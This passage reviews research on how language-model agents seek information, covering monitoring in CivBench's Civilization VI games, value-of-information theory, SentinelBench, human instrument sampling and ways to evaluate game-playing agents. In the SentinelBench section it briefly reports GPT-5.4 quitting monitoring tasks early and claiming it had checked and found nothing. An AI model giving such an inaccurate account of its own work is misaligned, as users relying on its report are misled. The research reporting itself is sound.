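An agent can also fail to use an answer that it did not expect. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity about the environment. Some agents may instead have treated using the solution as cheating, and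 these figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Prompting an agent to investigate before it plans has had mixed results. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, told models to test their assumptions first. When the task was to steer a robot arm that shifted every command by a fixed amount, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 80% of trials with this prompt, against 6% with the best of four other planning methods. GPT-4o succeeded in 22%, against 12%. But when GPT-4o had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing what it was already holding, it succeeded in 26% of trials with the prompt and 50% with the best alternative.

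An agent also has to judge when it has found enough. *SeekerGym* (2026) tests this on 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. Agents' estimates of how much they had found were imperfect, but after statistical correction they were usable as a signal to stop searching. How an agent organised what it retrieved affected results more than the choice of model, and the topic mattered more than either.

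### When a bit is worth nothing

EIG treats all uncertainty alike, whether or not it bears on a decision. As Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, explains, Claude Shannon's concept of information concerns the reduction in uncertainty, while the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, concerns what a person can gain by acting on it. The *value of information* of a question *q* is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns the answer before it decides:

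VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) max E[U(*a*) | *y*] − max E[U(*a*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, U(*a*) is the payoff of action *a*, and each maximum is over the actions open to the agent. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

Suppose a Civilization agent must either carry on with its own plan or divert its cities to stop a rival. Carrying on gives the agent a 60% chance of winning if the rival is not bidding for victory, and no chance if the rival is. Diverting gives it a 40% chance in both cases. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is bidding for victory, so carrying on gives it a 0.9 × 60% = 54% chance of winning, which is better than the 40% from diverting.

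Suppose an agent's current plan wins 60% of the time, unless the rival is bidding for victory, in which case it cannot win. If there is a 10% chance that the rival is doing so, the agent's overall chance of winning is 54%. The agent could ask which of two equally likely technologies the rival is researching. The answer would remove a full bit of uncertainty, but it is worth nothing if neither technology affects the agent's chance of winning. Asking whether the rival is bidding for victory yields only 0.47 bits on average, but the answer can change what the agent does. The agent keeps its plan if the answer is no, and switches to one that wins 40% of the time if the answer is yes. Its overall chance rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, so the question is worth 4 percentage points.

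The two measures also peak at different probabilities. The question about the bid is most informative when the probability of a bid is 50%, where learning the answer is worth 10 points. It is most valuable when that probability is one third, where the answer is worth 13.3 points, because the agent then has no reason to prefer either plan without the answer.

For some decisions, the value of a question equals the information it is expected to provide, measured in bits. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, calls a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Expected information gain (EIG) meets this definition because it equals the value of news to a forecaster whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. An agent trying to win a game has a different reward, so its questions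 can have a high average EIG without being useful.

When a query may have a cost, the usual rule is to subtract it from the query's expected value and ask only if the result is positive. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents. The choosing aid in Battleship works roughly this way, since once it has picked a question, it compares chances of a hit rather than bits of information.

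*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule on assistants that receive ambiguous requests. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, users could easily correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language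 models played the users throughout, so the figures may differ with real people.

### Why nobody can compute the ideal for Civilization

Battleship is unusually convenient for this comparison. Software can generate thousands of legal boards, a short program can answer any clear question about each one, the ships never move, and a shot's value is its chance of hitting. Even so, the aids look only one step ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions and shots is computationally intractable in general. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, the hidden pieces move, but programs can still list the possible positions.

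In Civilization VI, an agent would need a representative sample of what its rivals might own and intend, given all it has seen, and nobody has a program that produces one. Grand and colleagues wrote their board generator by hand and suggest that agents in richer settings might have to learn such a model of the world. The agent's queries also return whole reports, so it would have to predict a page of text instead of the yes or no that a Battleship Captain predicts.

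Estimating the value of an answer is harder still, because the payoff is a win or a loss that may come 100 turns later. An evaluator could save the game, play the rest many times with the answer and many times without it, and compare the results. At CivBench's prices, 100 full games would cost between $3,100 and $22,900 to evaluate one question on one turn. Starting from a late save would be cheaper, but random variation could still hide a difference as small as the 4 points in the example above.

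CivBench's logs record what was true on each turn, but not how likely a query's answer was given what the agent knew at the time. An evaluator who judges a missed query by its actual answer repeats the problem in the city-guessing study, where a lucky guess outscored a sound question. For a narrow question, such as whether a rival is bidding for victory, the evaluator can instead calculate the query's value from a stated probability and set of payoffs. Past games can help estimate the probability, but the payoffs are harder to estimate because they depend on how well the agent would have responded to the answer.

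## Do agents check on their rivals often enough?

The playbook in CivBench recommends checking every civilisation's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the models checked about once every 30 to 75 turns. Andrews and colleagues regard this as the clearest pattern in their data, because the agents had the tool and the advice to use it. The gap doesn't show whether the agents checked too rarely for their own good. That depends on what an agent gives up to make a check and what it can do with the result.

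### What the agents looked up

Andrews and colleagues measure monitoring with the *Proactive Monitoring Rate* (PMR):

PMR = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except infrastructure calls

Calls to `get_victory_progress` and `get_diplomacy` count as monitoring, while calls such as `end_turn` count as infrastructure. PMR ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the four model families. Victory checks alone made up 0.05% to 0.29% of calls, or 3.7 to 10.0 per game.

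A low percentage of calls spent checking on rivals means little by itself. An agent that followed the playbook exactly for 300 turns, checking diplomacy, religion and victory every 20 turns, would make 45 such calls. If it made 3,000 calls overall, those 45 would be 1.5%, which is within the models' range. The number of victory checks is better evidence of a shortfall, because the same agent would make 15 and no model family averaged more than 10.

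PMR also depends on how much else an agent does. An agent with ten cities gives more orders each turn than one with three, so the same number of checks produces a lower PMR. This complicates the finding that PMR does not rise towards the end of the game. If an agent makes more calls per turn as its empire grows, it has to make more checks per turn to keep its PMR constant. Still, the agents did not shift their effort towards monitoring as victory or defeat came closer.

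Wilkinson's essay describes an agent playing India that built a dominant science programme but missed France spreading Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them. Checking every 20 turns would have meant three or four checks in that period.

### Missed warnings

The agents lost 20 of the 23 games. In all 20, `get_victory_progress` would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. Andrews and colleagues counted a warning as missed if the agent never called the tool during the last 20 turns.

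| Model | Defeats with a detectable threat | Checked in the last 20 turns | Did not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The current version of the paper therefore reports eight missed warnings in 20 defeats. The first version, from September 2026, and Wilkinson's essay both gave seven. The numbers are too small to rank the models.

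Eight out of 20 sounds like neglect at the critical moment, but long intervals between checks would produce a similar number by chance. Suppose an agent checks every *T* turns, where *T* is at least 20, and the game ends at a random point in that cycle. The probability that the last 20 turns contain no check is

P(no check) = 1 − 20/*T*

The probability that a 20-turn window contains no check is 33% for an agent that checks every 30 turns and 73% for one that checks every 75. If the checks come at irregular times, the probability is about e^(−20/*T*), where *T* is the average number of turns between checks. This gives 51% and 77%. The observed share is 40%, but with only 20 games, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. Regular checks every 33 turns would produce about 40%. Nothing in the table suggests that agents checked less often than usual just before they lost. The missed warnings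 follow from the sparse checking, so they aren't separate evidence of a failure to monitor.

The 20-turn window is also a rough test of whether an agent knew about the threat. An agent that last checked 25 turns before the end may have seen the threat and started to respond, but it counts in the table as having missed the warning. An agent that first checked one turn before the end counts as having looked, although it could no longer do much. Even an agent that checks exactly every 20 turns would last check 10 turns before the end on average.

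In 12 of the 20 defeats, the agent checked during the window and still lost, so it's hard to say how many of the other eight losses a check would have prevented. The table covers only defeats, so it doesn't show whether agents checked more often in the games they won, and three victories would be too few for a useful comparison. It also leaves out false alarms, where a rival looked threatening but failed to win. An agent that diverts its cities after every such warning could do worse than one that checks less.

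Andrews and colleagues state that they have not shown that more monitoring would improve results. They also did not test a simple scripted player with the same tools. A script that checked on schedule and otherwise followed fixed rules would help show how much of the shortfall is specific to language models, and how much regular checking helps a player that makes little use of the answers.

### How often is enough?

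The best interval balances the cost of checking against the cost of finding out late. Suppose each check costs *c*, new threats arise at an average rate of λ per turn, and every turn that a threat goes unnoticed costs *L*. An agent that checks every *T* turns spends *c*/*T* per turn on checks. A threat is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 turns. The total cost per turn is

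C(*T*) = *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero:

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*L*))

For example, suppose a threat arises with probability 1% per turn, and one check loses the agent as much as two turns of delay, so that *c* = 2*L*. The best interval is √(4/0.01) = 20 turns, the same as the playbook's. The total loss per turn is then 0.20, measured in units of the loss from one turn's delay. Checking every 30 turns raises this only slightly, to 0.22, but checking every 75 turns doubles it to 0.40. The two ends of the range that Andrews and colleagues report could therefore have very different consequences.

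A check is only one call among thousands, so it probably delays the agent by less than two turns. If the delay is a tenth of a turn, the best interval falls to between four and five turns, which is shorter than even the playbook advises. But *L* may be small as well. If a rival needs 60 turns to complete its victory and the agent needs only 20 to stop it, finding out 10 turns late does no harm. If the agent could not stop the rival anyway, *L* is zero and checking is useless. CivBench provides no estimate of *L*, so the best interval for these agents is still unknown. A researcher could estimate the effect by forcing agents to check at different intervals and comparing the results. Andrews and colleagues suggest enforced monitoring schedules as future work.

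The formula assumes a constant rate of threats, but in Civilization VI the rate probably rises during the game. The best interval between checks is inversely proportional to the square root of that rate, so it halves when threats become four times as likely. A good player would therefore check more often late in the game, so the lack of any rise in PMR is more troubling than its low average.

A good player would also use the last answer to decide when to check again. It would check sooner on a rival that is one project away from winning than on one that has made no progress. There is some evidence that agents can benefit from choosing when to observe. In one task in *Words to World* (2026), agents diagnose health problems from measurements that arrive over time, and they decide how long to watch. Forcing them to watch for a fixed nine hours raised the cost of observation by 40.6% without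 making their diagnoses more accurate. Watching for longer did not reliably help either. Claude Opus 5 in one harness watched for 48 hours and put the right diagnosis first in only 55.6% of cases.

### How people watch instruments

Aircraft designers faced the same problem in the 1950s and 1960s. They feared that each new instrument would overload the pilot, and they could not calculate how much monitoring a panel required.

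*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from the idea that uncertainty about an instrument's reading grows from the moment a person looks away, because the reading changes and the person forgets it. Someone who only needs to know that a reading is within safe limits should look again once the probability of an unsafe reading passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how burdensome it is to look and how harmful it is to miss an unsafe reading. An agent that checks for a rival's bid once the probability of a bid passes 5% follows the same rule.

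A person who needs to know an instrument's exact reading at all times must look more often. According to the sampling theorem from communications engineering, a signal whose fastest component completes *W* cycles per second can be reconstructed from regular samples only if there are at least 2*W* samples per second. The person must therefore look twice as often at an instrument that fluctuates twice as fast.

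In one experiment, Senders and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two people who monitored six instruments that moved at different speeds. The table gives the average for the two people. The figures include a correction that in effect counts some long looks as several shorter ones, which mainly affects the fastest instruments.

| Fastest fluctuation (cycles per second) | Looks per second required by the rule | Looks per second observed |
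|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

People looked more often at faster instruments, as the theory predicts, but how often they looked varied less between instruments than the rule requires. They looked at the slowest instrument more than four times as often as necessary. Forgetting may explain some of the excess, since a person who can't remember a reading has to look again even if it has hardly changed.

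The Civilization agents made the opposite error with a slow signal, at least by the playbook's standard. But the comparison favors the people, because their instruments were in plain view, a look took about a third of a second, and monitoring was their only task. An agent in Civilization VI has to stop managing its cities and armies to ask about its rivals.

By the sampling theorem, an agent that checks every 20 turns can also track, roughly, changes that take at least 40 turns to rise and fall. If it checks every 75 turns, it can track only those that take at least 150, almost half of the longest possible game. A rival that builds up and completes a victory in 60 turns could do much of it between two such checks.

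Later work also accounted for the drawbacks of looking and of not looking. In *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) recorded three working pilots in a flight simulator. Besides the sampling rule, they tested a model in which the risk of ignoring an instrument grows with time and the pilot has to choose which instrument to look at next. In *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, Baron and Kleinman modelled the operator as a controller that makes the best use of imperfect readings, and calculated how the best sampling interval changes with the noise in those readings and the demands of the task.

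### Agents whose task is to watch

An agent that checks on its rivals too rarely during a game may be busy with other things. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) removes most of those other demands by making monitoring the task itself. It has ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a music service, where scripted events occur whether or not the agent does anything. In each of the 100 tasks, the agent must wait for something to happen and then respond, for example by reporting when a share price reaches $500 or applying for a job when a suitable one appears.

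In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice a change and report it. In another 42, it also has to act along the way, for instance by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still waiting when time runs out. An agent that announces success shortly before the deadline regardless of what it has seen therefore fails these 20 tasks.

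Maldaner and colleagues gave agents one of two ways to wait. With `sleep`, the agent does nothing for a number of seconds it chooses, then checks the page itself. With `wait_for`, the agent describes a condition, and a program compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second. When new text appears, the program has the language model check whether the condition is met. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly, on tasks lasting up to 10 minutes and on the same tasks stretched to as long as 40 minutes.

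| | `wait_for`, 10 min | `sleep`, 10 min | `wait_for`, 40 min | `sleep`, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 52 s | 42 s | 55 s | 39 s |

Agents with `sleep` checked too often. They typically slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and each check added another step to pay for. One 40-minute task cost $31.15. Checking this often let GPT-5.4 react about 10 to 16 seconds faster, at five to ten times the cost.

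An agent can check far too often for a few minutes and then miss the event because it has stopped checking. When the event never happened, GPT-5.4 waited to the end in only 70% of tasks with `sleep`, compared with 95% with `wait_for`. In some of the tasks where it stopped early, it reported that it had checked and found nothing. Most of its failures in the 40-minute tasks also came from giving up before the event.

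GPT-5.4 is also one of the models that checked victory progress less often than the playbook advised in CivBench. The two results suggest that the model has no fixed tendency to check too much or too little. In SentinelBench, the user asks it to watch one thing, and it has little else to do. In CivBench, the advice to check is part of a playbook of more than 200 lines, and the model has to give orders to dozens of units and cities between checks.

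The tasks that required action are closest to Civilization VI, because the agent had to open things to discover what they contained. They were also the hardest: GPT-5.4 completed 50% of them with `wait_for` and 60% with `sleep`, compared with 92% and 76% of the tasks that only required noticing a change. `wait_for` lost its advantage on the tasks that required action, probably because the program monitors only the open page.

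SentinelBench is more forgiving of late checks than a strategy game, because most of its conditions stay true once met, whereas a rival's victory in Civilization VI ends the game. SentinelBench's events also occur at random times, so an agent cannot learn when to expect them.

Agents struggled with time-dependent tasks even when they received notifications. Maldaner and colleagues cite results from Gaia2, an earlier benchmark built on simulated phone apps, where the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025), completed only 8.5% of the tasks that depended on timing.

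### Do agents notice that time has passed?

To check at sensible intervals, an agent has to account for the time since its last look. Cheng and colleagues found that models often answer from outdated information. They also found that models called a tool more often as the conversation grew longer, whether or not the messages had timestamps. They suggest that the models use the number of messages as a stand-in for the age of the information. Adding timestamps led most models to call tools more often, both when people thought a call was needed and when they thought it unnecessary.

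The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models also supports this. It mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, although every message had one. Of the prompts the researchers tried, only those with detailed examples of when to look again made a substantial difference, mainly for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. *ChronoState* (2026) explores a different approach, in which the surrounding system supplies the elapsed time through a hidden input instead of writing it into the conversation.

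If Civilization agents also judge how old their last check is by the amount of text since then, the timing of their checks would depend on the number of calls they make, not the number of turns. PMR would then stay roughly constant throughout the game, as it did in CivBench. Other explanations also fit this pattern, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are older than those in CivBench. The public logs record the turn and position of every call, so a researcher could test directly which better predicts the next victory check.

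### When looking takes game time

In Civilization VI, no rival moves until the agent ends its turn, however long it thinks. In a real-time game, the cost *c* of checking on a rival also includes whatever happens during the check.

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language-model agents play 171 matches of StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other. None played beyond a beginner's level. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based, and opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same.

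Suppose an agent needs 30 seconds to look, think and give an order, and then immediately starts again. If an attack begins at a random moment, the agent will take an average of 15 seconds to start its next look and another 30 to respond. It can't shorten this average delay of 45 seconds by checking more often, because it is already checking as often as it can. To respond sooner, it has to think less each time or leave some decisions to a faster system.

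In one match, Grok 4.6 gave only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. Some agents running on OpenAI's Codex exploited their opponents' slowness by sending a single worker across the map to harass them. The opponents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and neglected everything else while they did. Senders and colleagues describe this problem as a queue, in which one source of information must wait while the observer deals with another.

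Codex agents often tried to avoid the queue by creating separate subagents for the economy, unit production and army control. But the subagents hardly communicated, and the one controlling the army sent each new unit straight into battle without information about the larger force the others were planning.

Swerdlow suggests that the time spent thinking may explain why some models did better when set to reason less. The evidence for this is weak. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of 18 matches at medium effort, 12 at low and 11 at the highest setting listed, a difference of only one or two wins. The newer Astra model did better at higher settings. It won all 18 matches at the highest setting, 16 at medium and 14 at low, even though it took about twice as many actions per minute at low effort as at the highest.

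## What do win rates and final scores leave out?

CivBench's agents won 3 of their 23 games. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 lost all eight, and Kimi-K2.5 lost its only game. Andrews and colleagues tested these differences and got a p-value of 0.530, which means that four equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the win rates are not good evidence that Claude plays best.

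The overall win rate of 13% is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 32%. It also combines results from two different tasks. All three wins came on Ground Control and none on Snowflake, which allows only military victory.

### The price of more certainty

With eight games per model, only an extreme difference in wins would be statistically significant. If one model lost all eight, the other would have to win at least five to reach the usual 5% threshold.

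Suppose one model really wins 10% of its games and another 30%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equal. The number of games needed per model is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates and *p̄* is their average. This gives 62 games per model. At $31 to $229 a game, each model would cost between $1,900 and $14,200 to test and would keep one computer busy for 5 to 21 days. Telling a 20% win rate from a 30% one would take about 290 games per model.

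### Why score does not solve the problem

Andrews and colleagues compared the models again using final scores, dividing each agent's score by the winner's. This separated the models no better than wins did (p = 0.594), even though a score can take more values than a win or a loss.

Score also doesn't show who won. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson describes an agent playing Mali that won while last in score. A civilisation wins a science victory by completing space projects, whatever its score, and all three wins in the 23 games were science victories. In the game that gives the essay its title, the agent had outbuilt and outearned every rival by the middle of the game, but France won.

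Another problem with dividing by the winner's score is that the result depends on who won. An agent with 400 points gets 0.8 if it loses to a rival with 500, but 1.14 if it loses to a rival with 350. A winner always gets 1, even if it had the lowest score in the game. Andrews and colleagues note that a long Claude game against a strong Korea can produce a lower figure than a GPT game that ended 100 turns earlier against weaker opponents.

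Raw mid-game scores suggest a difference between the models. By turn 200, Claude averaged 547 points and GPT-5.4 averaged 418, each with a spread of about ±110 points. Claude's lead came mainly from science. The difference is worth testing with more data, but there are too few games so far to conclude that the models differ.

### Thirteen measures, one possible signal

A useful measure of a model should give similar values each time the same model plays, and different values for different models. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) expresses this as a share of the total variance:

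ICC = σ²(between models) / (σ²(between models) + σ²(within a model))

A value near 1 means that most of the variation comes from differences between models. A value of 0 means that knowing which model played does not help predict the measurement. Estimates can fall below 0 when the models' averages differ less than expected from random variation between games alone.

Andrews and colleagues calculated the ICC of 13 measures on the 19 Ground Control games. The table gives a selection.

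| Measure | ICC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Map explored by turn 100 | 0.717 | 0.0065 |
| Map explored by turn 50 | 0.458 | 0.0113 |
| Turns played | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| Science output at the end | 0.039 | 0.527 |
| Military strength at the end | −0.035 | 0.407 |
| Cities at turn 100 | −0.124 | 0.343 |
| Cities at the end | −0.170 | 0.872 |

Only exploration by turn 100 stands out, and even that may be luck, because testing 13 measures gives 13 chances of a false alarm. Its p-value is 0.0065, which is above the 0.0038 threshold set by the strictest common correction, 5% divided by the number of tests. If the tests were independent and the models did not differ on any measure, at least one p-value this low would still turn up about 8% of the time. Exploration by turn 50 adds little independent support, because land explored by then also counts at turn 100.

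If the signal is real, it may only reflect whether a model follows one piece of advice. The playbook recommends setting a scout to explore automatically early in the game, and a model that does this could explore much more of the map without playing better in other ways. Andrews and colleagues also state that final score had an ICC near zero, although score is not among the 13 published measures.

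Some papers conclude that win rates and final scores compress hundreds of decisions into one number, so they measure behaviour with metrics such as PMR and RAG@K (the share of stated commitments that an agent carries out). Another option is to get more information about success from each game.

### Estimating the chance of winning on every turn

Chen and colleagues, whose Civilization V benchmark is also called CivBench, estimated at every turn how likely each player was to win, as sports analysts do for teams at half-time.

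The study covers 307 games with eight players each. Seven language models filled most of the seats, and the game's built-in AI filled the rest. The language models made only the strategic decisions, such as which victory to pursue, what to research and how aggressive to be. The built-in AI moved the units and ran the cities for every player, which kept the average cost down to about $6 per language-model player.

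Chen and colleagues trained several statistical models on records of these games, 194 games in which the built-in AI played itself, and 50 games with a deliberately weakened player. For each turn, a model receives up to 23 facts about every player, including technologies, cities, military strength and votes in the World Congress, and learns to predict the winner. The simplest model uses only each player's share of the total score. For their main results, they chose a small neural network that compares all eight players at once.

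They checked these estimates in three ways, first by measuring accuracy on games that the model had not trained on. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a future winner than to a future loser. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. For the last column, the researchers split the games by whether language models took part, then trained the models on one kind and tested them on the other.

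| Estimator | AUC | Log loss | Log loss on a different kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all eight players | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Score only | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.297 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.278 |

The second check was whether the models relied on plausible signs of success, and mostly they did. For example, falling behind in technology lowered a player's estimated chance of winning. Military strength mattered surprisingly little, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a player's score already reflects much of that strength, and that data from a single turn doesn't show which way a war is going.

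The third check was a comparison of the estimators with each other. Ratings based on different estimators ranked the players in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, so the choice of estimator matters little. But the estimators all learned from the same games and could share the same errors.

Score alone tracks progress toward victory fairly well overall, but only because it works for conquest. Captured cities, land and population all add to the conqueror's score, so a player close to conquering the world usually leads on points, while players who win by science, culture or diplomacy often don't. An evaluator who used score to track progress would therefore undervalue the kind of victory that CivBench's agents achieved.

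### Ratings and strategic profiles

To rate the players, Chen and colleagues averaged each player's estimated chances over a game, giving later turns more weight, and compared the averages. In 146 of 551 games, the winner did not have the best average, sometimes because it completed a surprise science victory. The researchers adjusted these games so that the winner came first. The order of the top ten was the same without this adjustment.

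The built-in AI's rating was fixed at 1500. The weakened player, which chose technologies and policies at random and kept most other settings at neutral values, got 1339. On the usual Elo scale, the built-in AI would finish ahead of it about 72% of the time. Each language model played in two setups, and all 14 combinations beat the weakened player. Four of them, using Kimi-K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, had ratings between 1491 and 1503, too close to the built-in AI's to distinguish. None was significantly better. All seven models are well behind the strongest of late 2026.

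Even this method needs many games. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, but others took 50 to 60. One version of Qwen-3.5 looked like a 1550 player after a few strong early games and ended up around 1425.

The turn-by-turn records also show how each model tried to win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% to 78% of its time pursuing science, depending on the setup. Two copies of it played in each of its games, so they often competed for the same victory. MiniMax-M2.5 mostly pursued culture in one setup but got its best rating when it pursued diplomacy. That rating comes from only 15 games, and the model may have chosen diplomacy mainly when its position already favoured a diplomatic win.

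Most language models changed their target two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. The models usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was below one in eight, the average for eight players. Chen and colleagues interpret these switches as reactions to trouble. But when one player is far ahead, most of the others are below one in eight, so switches made at random times would often look like reactions to trouble too. A better test would compare a player's chance of winning just before a switch with its chance on other turns.

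### A position is not a picture of what the player knew

Win-probability models rate a player's position using facts about every player, including facts the player may not know. Suppose two agents in Civilization VI are in identical positions and a rival is 30 turns from victory. One agent checked on the rival last turn, and the other last checked 75 turns ago. The model gives both the same estimate, although only the first has seen a reason to act.

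A model that estimates an agent's chance of winning from the full position can show when the agent got into trouble, but not whether the agent knew. An evaluator could train a second model to estimate that chance using only the information the agent had retrieved. If the first estimate is 5% and the second is 20%, the agent's information made its position look better than it was. The 15-point gap would measure how misleading that information was, but not what the agent believed, since the agent may have misread or forgotten the answers it received.

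The estimates are also based on how the rest of the game went for the players in the training data, so they would undervalue an agent that is unusually good at turning weak positions into wins.

### Removing luck from results

Poker researchers have a different way to learn more from a small number of games. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that removes much of the luck from a result by using what an evaluator knows after a hand, including the hidden cards. Without such a correction, luck can make even a long match inconclusive. When four professionals beat the program Claudico by a large margin over 80,000 hands, the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance.

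The basic idea is to estimate how valuable each random event was and subtract the part that was luck:

corrected result = actual result + Σ (average value before the event − value after the event)

Suppose a player is equally likely to get a good hand, worth about +10 chips, or a bad one, worth about −10. The average value before the deal is 0, so the correction subtracts 10 from the player's result with the good hand and adds 10 with the bad one. If the player wins 12 chips with the good hand and loses 7 with the bad one, the corrected results are +2 and +3. The average is 2.5 both before and after the correction, but the two results are now 1 chip apart instead of 19.

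The correction does not favour anyone, even if the estimated values are wrong, because lucky and unlucky events cancel out on average for any fixed set of values. Poor estimates remove less of the luck or, in bad cases, add noise.

AIVAT extends this in two ways when the evaluator knows a player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. It corrects for lucky choices as well as lucky cards, because good poker players choose some actions at random. It also averages the results for all the hands the player could have held, weighted by their probability. This works because the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way against any of those hands.

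In no-limit Texas Hold 'Em, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of results from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation only to 21.3.

The most famous use of AIVAT was to evaluate Pluribus, a poker program that played 10,000 hands against five human professionals at a time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 88, so the raw result could not show whether it was better or worse than its opponents. After the AIVAT correction, the estimate became a win of 48 thousandths per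 hand, with a standard error of 25.

That improvement depended on knowing Pluribus's strategy, which Kim and Sandholm did not have. An established method that corrects only for the cards left the standard error at 85. Their own version, which gives less weight to hands whose values are uncertain, reduced it to 75.

An evaluator could abuse the method by choosing the estimated values after seeing the results. In one demonstration, this produced overwhelming statistical evidence that every player had won, and then equally strong evidence that every player had lost. An evaluator must therefore fix these values before looking at the games.

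### What a Civilization version would need

Applying the full method to Civilization VI would require the odds of every random event, and some of these could be obtained. In the sample turn that Andrews and colleagues print, the tool predicts that a horse archer's shot will do about 45 points of damage, and it does 47. An evaluator who knew the full range of possible damage could correct for the two points gained by luck. The built-in opponents' random choices would be harder to include, because the evaluator would need the probability of each one.

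The evaluator would also need to know the agent's strategy, such as how likely it was to attack on a given turn. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, but many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same order. To estimate the probability of an attack, the evaluator might therefore have to run the model many times from the same point.

A win-probability model like Chen and colleagues' could estimate the value of each position if someone first trained it on other Civilization VI games. Averaging over what a player might have held would be the hardest part to transfer from poker. A poker rival cannot see the hidden cards, but a Civilization rival may see an agent's army and respond to it, so an evaluator cannot swap in a different army and assume the rival would have acted the same way.

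CivBench already removes some luck more simply, by giving every model the same maps and random seeds. This makes comparisons fairer, but a model that happens to suit one of the maps would still look better than it is. If the evaluator knew how often an agent normally checks on a rival, the method could correct for an unlucky lapse. Even with all these corrections, the agent's average score would reflect the harm from generally checking too rarely, as it should.

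### How models prepare for strong opponents

Results can also hide how a model reached its level of play. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), nine language models each had one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. They could play practice games against 13 existing programs and read reports of those games. Each model made five attempts, and each finished program then played 234 games against the same 13 opponents.

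GPT-6 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly tied behind them, with win rates of 37% to 39%. Even GPT-6 Astra's programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs.

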